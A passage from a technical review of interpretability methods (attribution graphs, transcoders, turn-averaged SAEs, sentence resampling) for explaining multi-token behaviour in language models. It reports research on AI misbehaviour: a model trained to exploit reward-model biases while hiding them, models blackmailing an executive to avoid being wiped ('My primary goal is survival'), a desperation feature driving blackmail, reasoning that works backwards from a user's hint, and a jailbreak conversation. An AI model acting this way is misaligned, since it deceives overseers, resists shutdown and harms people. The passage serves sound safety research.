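The number of questions used for attribution also made little difference to the gains. Strengthening the components gave 82.8% on GSM8K with one question, 83.2% with ten and 83.6% with 500. The researchers report that estimates from ten or fewer questions were noisy and that silencing the components became much more effective with 20 or more. Even with 500 questions, the result was one point below the 84.6% in their main comparison, which otherwise followed the same protocol, and one point is a large discrepancy when the whole gain is about two.

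There is better evidence that the method selects neurons consistently. The neurons selected for different test sets overlapped by 0.50 to 0.69, where 1 means identical selections, compared with about 0.1 for random selections. Neurons chosen on GSM8K also improved accuracy on MATH-500, and vice versa. These tests require similar skills, so we would expect these results if the neurons contribute to reasoning, but neurons that matter for writing in general would also overlap.

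### Rewards for other behaviours

The reward can measure behaviour other than correctness. In one experiment, Li and colleagues instead counted expressions such as "wait" and "double check", which often show that a model is reconsidering its work. When they strengthened the components they had found in a small reasoning model, the average count rose from 113.9 to 156.5 per answer.

In another experiment, they based the reward on the length of the answer. As they increased the scaling factor from 0.5 to 2, average length fell from 2,777 tokens to 1,795 and accuracy rose from 73% to 79%. The drop in length is puzzling because their formula rewards longer answers, so strengthening the components should have lengthened them. They also mention rewarding conciseness, which would fit the result.

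Their safety experiment is the closest to chiding, because harmful answers can take many forms and a judge has to recognise them. An automatic classifier labelled each answer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as harmful or not, and this label was the reward. The share of harmless answers rose from 89.5% to 90.3% when the researchers strengthened the chosen neurons, and fell to 85.8% when they weakened them. When they selected neurons by activation, the shares were 89.6% and 89.1% respectively. The fall of 3.7 points suggests that the method found neurons with some influence on harmfulness. But most harmless answers did not depend on these neurons, and damage to the model's general abilities could also have made some answers worse.

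### How it differs from the proposal

Both methods average policy gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations, but they sample differently. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* samples new completions at each point on the path. The formula for Integrated Policy Gradient uses completions from the unaltered model at every point and recomputes only their log-probabilities, even though Li and colleagues' derivation of it requires new samples at each point.

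In the toy case, this shortcut would cancel the benefit of integration. If we always sample at $z=1$, where half of the completions chide, and subtract the average score of 0.5, the expected gradient is

$$0.5\cdot0.5\cdot2(1-R(z))+0.5\cdot(-0.5)\cdot(-2R(z))=0.5$$

at every setting. The attribution is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.381, exactly what the gradient at $z=1$ would have given without any path. In a real network the slopes vary in more complicated ways, so integration could still help. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the scale, and the attributions no longer add up to a change in accuracy.

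The methods also differ in which positions they count. As written, the formula for Integrated Policy Gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the activations at the step that produced it, so it leaves out most of the prompt and any influence an activation has on later tokens through attention. Dupre la Tour and Mossing count only the prompt. If a blame feature is active at "again" and attention heads carry its effect to the end of the apology, their method could detect the feature at "again", while Integrated Policy Gradient could credit only the heads' output at the end of the apology. The proposal's dials can cover both the prompt and the completion.

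Finally, the proposal can assign a dial to each edge, so it could produce a circuit. Integrated Policy Gradient ranks components within one layer, so its list has the same gaps as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's.

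## Tracing the steps between features with attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps between features, which a ranked list of features leaves out. It starts from one output token and works back through the features that promoted it, the features that activated those, and eventually the words of the prompt. The graph explains only that token, so to explain a longer response, researchers have to pick a token where something important is decided, then test whether their findings hold for the rest of the text.

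### Building a graph for one token

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs at Anthropic for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer kind, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

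$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

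This design shortens the chains of features. On a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with Copenhagen features in the first layer only.

If we replace all the MLPs with these features, we get a simplified copy of the model that isn't very accurate. The largest copy of the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though the test left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy by adding back any difference between the imitated and real MLP outputs as an "error node", whose origin the graph cannot explain. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that each head gives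 to earlier tokens) and the factors by which the model's normalisation steps rescale its vectors. On that one prompt, the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effects between its features are linear.

The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and the weight $w_{s\to t}$ is fixed for that prompt. The effects on a feature add up to the total input that its JumpReLU receives. Suppose a feature for repeated mistakes has an activation of 2 at the word "again" and a weight of 0.9 to the blame feature at the end of the apology, so its effect is 1.8. If a politeness feature contributes −0.6 and an error node +0.6, the blame feature's total input is 1.8. (These numbers are invented too.)

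Even a short prompt can have millions of such effects, so the researchers keep only the features that matter most for the output. They take the absolute size of each effect and divide it by the total for the same target. The feature for repeated mistakes supplies 1.8 out of 3.0, or 60%, of the blame feature's input. If the blame feature supplies 30% of the input to the logit of "Honestly", the path through both is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With all these shares in a matrix $N$, the sum over paths of every length is

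$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

Dropping the least influential features typically removes about nine in ten features and leaves about 20% less of the behaviour explained. A researcher then labels the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and groups features that play the same role.

The words a model has already written are inputs to the graph, just like the prompt, so a graph for a late word in a reproach does not explain why the model began the reproach.

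### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry. When asked for a rhyming couplet and given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers first traced "rabbit". The graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose its rhyme when it reached the end of the line. They then traced "like" and found that the same "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons. From these two graphs, they inferred that the model had picked a likely ending in advance and written the line to fit it.

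They tested this by changing the features at the line break and having the model write the whole line again. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote lines that ended in "habit" instead, with earlier words to match. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the added word. For example, a line about the peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Changing the same features at other tokens in the couplet had no effect on the last word.

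This is good evidence about multi-token behaviour, because the test resampled the entire line and the line's structure changed. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack some of these features, or the model may not always plan. Rhyme also suits the method unusually well because the plan is a single word, which a feature can represent. A model that is about to scold the user may not represent any particular word in advance.

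### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data described a fictional study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to exploit other biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting.

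The researchers trained a new transcoder on this model and found a feature for the biases. It was active in all 100 of a set of short conversations between a human and an assistant, whatever they were about, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversational format. They then traced one token in each of three responses and suppressed this feature together with several related ones:

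| Response | Token traced | Result of suppressing the bias features |
|---|---|---|
| a poem, followed by an unrequested verse about the poem | "And", which begins the extra verse | probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12% |
| a list of law schools, followed by unrelated civic advice | the first word after the list | advice to call 911 fell from 42% to 6% of samples, and advice to vote from 56% to 0% |
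| "Chocolate" as the best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | the answer changed to "vegetables" |

The law school case is the most similar to chiding. The advice could take many forms, so the researchers sampled 50 completions and counted how many contained it. They traced the word where the model changes the subject. The bias features promoted openings such as "remember" and "by the way", and activated features for reporting emergencies and for civic engagement, which correspond to the two kinds of advice. The graph for one word thus identified features that influenced several versions of the response, as the samples confirmed. The word was a good choice because either kind of advice could still follow it.

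In the chocolate case, the graph showed that the path through the bias features was weak and that features for ordinary cooking promoted "chocolate" more strongly. This suggests that training had also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate in any recipe. An analyst who only used steering might have concluded that the hidden goal was the main cause, because suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer.

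These results do not show how well the method would work in a real audit, because the researchers knew the hidden goal and had trained their transcoder on the documents that described it.

### A preschool persona and a convenient calculation

In August 2025, Kauvar described a smaller case in the same series of informal updates as Goel and colleagues' work. The system prompt described Claude 3.5 Haiku as a preschool student, and the user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, called this "a big math problem for grown-ups" and suggested playing with blocks. Without the system prompt, it answered correctly.

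Kauvar does not say which token the graph explains, but it was probably one of the first, because the circuit leads to features for "I don't know". The graph runs from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, which promote "I don't know". A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributes. This feature is inactive on a question about the square root of 25, which the persona answers, and strengthening it there makes the persona more likely to refuse.

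In another test, Kauvar strengthened the first persona feature threefold on the question "How old are you?", without the preschool prompt. The model answered "I'm 5 years old!" instead of explaining that it is an AI. This suggests the feature can produce the persona in a different conversation, but it doesn't show that the feature caused the answer about 27. The proposed circuit also doesn't explain the offer to play with blocks.

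Sometimes the researchers could check a graph by changing the prompt instead of the features. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23423, which it could not calculate, and then multiplying by 5. The prompt said that the user had got a final answer of 4, and the model claimed that the cosine was 0.8. The graph for the digit "8" led back to the user's answer and to features for dividing by 5, so the model had apparently worked backwards from the hint. When the researchers changed the hint, the whole passage of reasoning consistently changed to reach the new answer, as expected from the graph for that one digit.

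But the graph did not show why the model used the hint. That depended on which earlier tokens the attention heads gave weight to, and the method freezes those weights.

### Explaining where attention goes

A graph built with frozen attention can explain almost nothing. After a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes the next mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model picked that word out of the passage.

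Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. A head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by computing a score from the vectors at two positions: the one that is looking for information and the one where it may find it. If SAE features describe both vectors, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

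$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k\;\approx\;\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j$$

Here $x_q$ is the vector at the attending position and $x_k$ is the vector at the earlier one. The active features in $x_q$ have activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and those in $x_k$ have activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. Other terms account for biases and for what the SAE fails to capture. A large term means that its pair of features helped make the head attend to the earlier position.

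For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally" from only the attention scores of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. In the birthday example, this analysis could show whether heads at the end of the apology attend to "again" because of a feature for repeated mistakes.

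In this extension, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs instead of transcoders at every layer to find out which heads carry each effect. The drawback is that effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt. The scores also do not fully explain attention because earlier tokens compete for it, so an analyst still has to compare scores by hand to find out why a head ignored a token.

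The missing parts of the model's activations cause difficulties here too. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that features for correct answers drew attention to the right option, but they could not trace in detail how the model recognised that option as correct, because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in error nodes.

### Describing a feature by what it affects

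Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, so features with very different effects can look alike. In an example from May 2026, Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

The later features that each one affects explain the difference. The first leads to features for naming colours, and the second leads to features for writing their numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

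They ranked these connections with a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). The direct weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ can be large even if the two are never active together, in which case it never has any effect. TWERA therefore multiplies it by a measure of how strongly the first feature is active when the second one is:

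$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

To test whether this information helps, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored its ranking from 0 (the right feature came first) to 1 (it came last). Random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with only the activating texts, 0.446 when it also saw the promoted tokens, and 0.355 when it saw the downstream features as well. Ten groups is a small sample, and 0.355 is still far from perfect. But with only the activating texts, which researchers rely on most to describe features, Opus did little better than guessing, though the researchers had chosen these features because they look alike.

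The same distinction could matter for chiding, since a feature for text *about* blame may look much like one that makes the model blame someone. Goel and colleagues found a similar distinction among several features for desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested these features in a scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Most led to features about discussing desperation, but one led to features about acting on it. The model resorted to blackmail only when they strengthened that one.

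### Graphs made of neurons

An attribution graph can use the model's own MLP neurons instead of a trained dictionary of features, which removes the error nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Earlier attempts had produced very large circuits, partly because they used the values in the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

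Arora and colleagues also switched from integrated gradients to a faster attribution method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation. In a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between forms such as "is" and "are" almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because each of its neurons may respond to several unrelated things. In a second test, which used prompts about the capital of the state containing a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons with recognisable roles. Some neurons linked the city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer. The grammar test measured the difference between two logits at one position, so using neurons does not by itself extend the method to multi-token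 behaviour.

### Tracing more than one token

Software has made it easier to trace other scores. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that builds graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. It can also trace any function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

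In the birthday example, that would be enough to trace the behaviour itself. The log-odds of chiding are

$$\log\big(e^{\ell_{\text{Honestly}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{Next}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{She}}}\big)-\ell_{\text{end}}$$

where each $\ell$ is a logit. A graph for this score should give little weight to the tone feature, which only moves probability from one reproach to another. Simply including all three words in the default graph would not have the same effect, because the pruning keeps features that matter for any of them.

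This works only because the next token decides everything in our example. The logits at one position don't show whether "Next time" will begin a reproach or an offer of help, and a judge's score for a finished reply is not a function of those logits. Hanna and colleagues describe the method as suited to behaviour "expressible as a single next-token prediction". However, the library can also steer a model while it writes a longer text. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed features for Spanish in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the model continued it in English. An analyst can therefore use a graph for one token to choose features, then test them on whole replies.

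Another approach would be to combine graphs from several positions, most simply by tracing the summed log-probability of one reproach. That would still explain only one wording, but comparing the reproach with a plain apology would help. The graphs for both completions contain the same features on the prompt, with the same effects on one another, and differ only in how those features influence the later text. Subtracting each feature's influence on one completion from its influence on the other would give a ranking like Dupre la Tour and Mossing's, but with the links between the features.

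Joining graphs end to end is harder. If the graph for "calendars" leads back to "Honestly", a second graph can explain "Honestly". But the model sampled "Honestly" at random from its output distribution, so we cannot simply multiply the effects along the combined path. A feature may have raised the probability of "Honestly" only slightly, but once the model has sampled the word, the word has its full effect on what follows.

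Several groups have combined information across tokens in other ways. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses token graphs. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* attributes a whole span of output to input tokens in a single pass, whereas tracing each token separately takes computation that grows with the square of the span's length. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) is closer to circuit research, since it models neuron activations as well as interactions between tokens. It aggregates the dependencies it traces across layers and uses the resulting graphs to study multi-step reasoning.

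Feature graphs from different replies are also hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature active on all of them. If prompts that lead to the same word share no feature, two reproaches could have similar causes but share few features in their graphs. Merging the graphs would then require matching features by meaning, which researchers currently do by hand. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits for individual prompts into a coherent mechanism. The overview from several laboratories by Lindsey and colleagues also leaves automatic merging to future work. It compares a graph to a record of one run of a program rather than to the program itself.

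### How far to trust a graph

Error nodes are the most visible weakness. For the largest transcoder on Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs show where something is missing, and that they could identify interesting mechanisms despite the gaps. But when a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Unusual prompts like this one are often those safety researchers most want to understand.

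A more serious concern is that a transcoder can reproduce the model's activations through different steps from the model's own. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph leaves out this exchange, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the model works that way. The overview describes a similar difficulty with addition. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs show something more like a lookup table of number pairs.

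Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the results of experiments on the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also made the same change in the real model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less reliable than short ones.

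The usual answer is to test each important step in the original model, as the researchers did for the rhymes and the hidden goal. These tests are fairly coarse because the researchers typically change whole groups of features at once, often by more than the features normally vary, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Their technique also holds some activations fixed, so part of the agreement between the tests and the graph is automatic. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. This favours tests like the one on the law school list, which counted what the model wrote.

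Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. If a model scolds a user because a feature for restraint did not activate, the graph for "Honestly" will not contain that feature. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts, one that produces the behaviour and one that doesn't, and including features active on either. This works if the analyst can find a suitable second prompt, such as one without the word "again".

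Reading the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced person can usually understand a graph within one or two hours when the method works, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, reading a graph for every token of a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours, and most of the graphs would only show how the model finished its sentences. Choosing a few important tokens makes the work manageable, but the analyst may choose the wrong ones.

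Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They warn of a significant chance that the method will miss a computation that matters for safety. If it found no sign of a hidden motive, they would count this as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

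## Units of explanation longer than one token

An SAE describes each token separately. If 128 features are active at every token, a 200-token reply has 25,600 activations to look through, and many of them reflect only grammar or the particular word. Several groups have therefore tried longer units: a whole conversation turn, a sentence, or a stretch of the prompt with a particular role.

### One description for a whole turn

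Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations before looking for features. They did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. For a turn $T$, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they compute

$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct $\bar{x}$. What the model represents about the current word changes from token to token and mostly averages out. A topic or tone that persists through the turn remains.

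The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. For comparison, Der and colleagues trained a per-token SAE on the same conversations, with the same dictionary size of 32,768 features. Claude labelled each feature after reading the texts that activated it most.

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. One of the top turn-averaged features was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", and another was about confident numerical mistakes. The top per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, and none were about the error.

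This example is less conclusive than it looks. The texts that most activate the first feature include other wrong answers to the same puzzle. If chatbots nearly always get such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle itself would receive the same label. To help settle this, one could give Qwen the right answer and check whether the feature stays inactive. The dataset is also older than Qwen2.5, so another model wrote "95" and Qwen only read it. The feature may therefore show that Qwen recognised a mistake, but it does not explain why a model made one.

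Der and colleagues also compared the two SAEs on 2,000 turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given a list of features, the judge had to pick the matching turn out of ten. It succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with per-token features, which often correspond to a rare word or phrase. The judge then read a summary of each turn, covering 24 aspects such as topic, tone and intent, and chose the list of features that described the turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list 79.7% of the time. (The shorter account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 gives 77%.)

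Sonnet's preference for the turn-averaged list depends on how it is asked. It chose that list only 50.6% of the time when the researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the turn-averaged list with or without this technique, and the list also scored higher on a measure that compared embeddings instead of asking a judge. The turn-averaged features probably give fuller descriptions, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

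Another experiment is more relevant to chiding because it used replies that Qwen wrote itself. Der and colleagues instructed Qwen to behave badly in some replies and well in others, then looked for features much more active in the bad ones. For replies intended to cause harm, the top turn-averaged feature was "Dismissive, critical, and insulting interpersonal speech toward others". Its average activation was 326 times higher than in the well-behaved replies. An analyst could use such a feature to search for reproaches that are worded in different ways. But these rankings are noisy. For example, when the researchers told Qwen to invent facts, the top feature was for *declining* to make predictions.

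### What averaging loses

The average does not record where each activation occurred. A blame direction with an activation of 40 at one token of a 200-token turn adds as much to the average as an activation of 0.2 at every token. A brief but decisive signal, such as the one at "again" in the birthday prompt, can therefore be hard to detect in the average. Averaging over the reply also mixes tokens from before and after the reproach begins, so a feature may be active only because the reproach has already begun.

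Der and colleagues built attribution graphs with one node for each active feature per turn and layer. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, this gives about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 for a per-token graph. The smaller graph loses the causal path from one token to the next but keeps a coarse path between turns.

The researchers tried this on a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph led from a feature for repetitive text to one for jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the path led to "JSON" and the names of chemical compounds instead. The researchers assembled the final diagram by hand, and it covers only this one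 conversation. As with the puzzle, the graph shows how Qwen processed the conversation but doesn't explain why the original chatbot broke down.

In a more systematic test of the graphs on 300 conversations, adding a feature's direction throughout a turn almost always had an effect of the predicted sign on a later feature. The size of the effect matched the prediction less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token ones, and the match worsened as conversations grew longer. The test did not measure changes in what the model wrote.

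A compromise is to train a single SAE in which half of the features reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. This nested SAE reconstructed single tokens almost as well as the per-token one, and its graphs explained more of the computation than those of either alternative. However, the judge preferred its descriptions in only 31.5% of comparisons.

### Resampling from a sentence onwards

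A sentence has a fixed place in the text and is often long enough to express one step of an argument. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason at length before answering, one sentence at a time. They cut off the reasoning just before a sentence $S_i$, had the model continue many times, and compared the final answers with those from continuations that kept $S_i$.

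Sometimes the model simply writes the same thing again, which says little about whether the sentence matters. The researchers therefore count only continuations whose new sentence $T_i$ differs from $S_i$ in meaning, according to an embedding model. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays and $A'$ is the answer when another takes its place. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

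Suppose a reasoning model thinks about the birthday prompt before replying and writes, "This user keeps letting her down." It then chides the user in 60% of continuations, but in only 20% if it writes something different at that point. The importance of the sentence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}\approx 0.33$$

The measure has no sign, so we have to look at the two rates to see that the sentence encouraged the reproach.

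Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one right and one wrong solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences each, and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, in which the model is interrupted and has to answer immediately, ranks calculations highest. But once a model has decided to do a calculation, the calculation usually follows, so resampling attributes the effect to the decision.

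In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, overlooking a leading zero. Then it suggested converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have revealed the suggestion's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

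### Ideas that come back, and the blackmail case

If we remove a sentence, the model may express the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this by a sentence's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling its idea survives. In each round, they resample from the sentence and look for its closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there. They then compute counterfactual++ importance, which uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

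Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." They took 20 blackmailing chains of thought from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

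Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, noticeably lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. The simpler measure, counterfactual importance, had differed little between types of sentence.

Self-preservation could still play a part in the blackmail despite this result. The prompt includes notice of the wipe and an instruction to consider what the assistant's situation means for its goals, so the motive could affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and note that their measures do not cover the model's internals.

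The result for planning sentences also needs caution because the researchers kept only continuations that contain nothing similar to the plan. A continuation with no plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so this selection could produce a high score even if the original sentence had little effect. Similar selection would tend to raise the self-preservation score, so the fact that this score is near zero is more informative.

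Inserting sentences can also give misleading results. When Macar and colleagues added handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at the same point, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. In their ICLR 2026 slides, the researchers suggest that the model treats sentences it did not produce as errors, then ignores or overwrites them. Inserting "I should be kind" into the birthday reasoning might therefore do nothing, even if such a thought would normally prevent a reproach.

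Sometimes no single sentence in a chain of thought determines the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose chains of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common.

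Sentences with the same role can also be worded differently across completions. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues grouped sentences by meaning and estimated how much each group changed the chance of an interview. For instance, sentences that described a candidate as overqualified lowered it. The same method could group differently worded remarks about a forgetful user.

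### From sentences to attention heads

Resampling a sentence shows where to look for a circuit, although the sentence is not itself an internal component. For example, resampling may show that "This user keeps letting her down" makes a reproach more likely, but it doesn't identify which features or heads led the model to write that sentence, or how the sentence affected the reply.

Bogdan and colleagues began to connect sentences to model components by measuring how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few sentences, and these are largely the same from one receiver head to another. Receiver heads attend most to sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or check earlier work.

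Attention from receiver heads correlated only weakly with a sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling (average rank correlation 0.22). A sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives, regardless of its content.

The researchers then ablated receiver heads while the model solved 32 problems, and compared the effect with that of ablating other heads in the same layers. Ablating 256 of the model's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 49% when they were receiver heads and to 53% when they were other heads, which is not a clear difference. Ablating 512 reduced it to 28% and 37% respectively. The receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more, but about a quarter of all the heads is far too large a group to explain any particular behaviour.

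### Labelling parts of the prompt by their role

To find out whether a circuit is general, researchers need to compare it across prompts. Automatic methods usually do this by adding up each edge's scores over all tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this.

If scores are summed over tokens, an edge that raises the log-odds of chiding by 0.5 at "again" and lowers them by 0.4 at "apology" totals only 0.1, so it looks unimportant. An edge that contributes 0.05 at each of 12 tokens totals 0.6 and ranks above one that contributes 0.5 at "again" and nothing elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, preventing scores from cancelling replaced about 17% of the edges in the top 1%. Ranking edges by their largest score instead of their total had a similar effect. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets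 of the data replaced only about 4%.

Haklay and colleagues instead score each edge separately at each position. They also score the connections attention heads make between positions, so a circuit can show that information moves from one particular part of the prompt to another.

This works directly when every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. For other prompts, the researchers divide the text into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and "Black Plague" would be the subject of a similar prompt. The score of an edge $e$ between two spans is

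$$\mathrm{score}(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,\sum_{i\in A_k}\,\sum_{j\in B_k}s_k(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the tokens of the two spans in prompt $k$. The number $s_k(i,j)$ is the edge's score from token $i$ to token $j$, or zero if the model has no such connection. The formula adds up the scores within each prompt and averages these sums over prompts.

A person or a language model can write the list of spans, which the researchers call a schema. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better schemas when it also received information about which tokens most influenced the studied model's output. With this information, its schema for prompts about dates separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did. Without it, Claude put all four digits in one span, and small circuits based on this schema reproduced the studied model's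 answers less well.

Haklay and colleagues ran tests on three tasks. They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and date completion in GPT-2 small. In the third task, Winobias, the model must identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to. For this task, they selected prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave a wrong answer that matched a gender stereotype. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to check how often a circuit gave the same final token as the full model.

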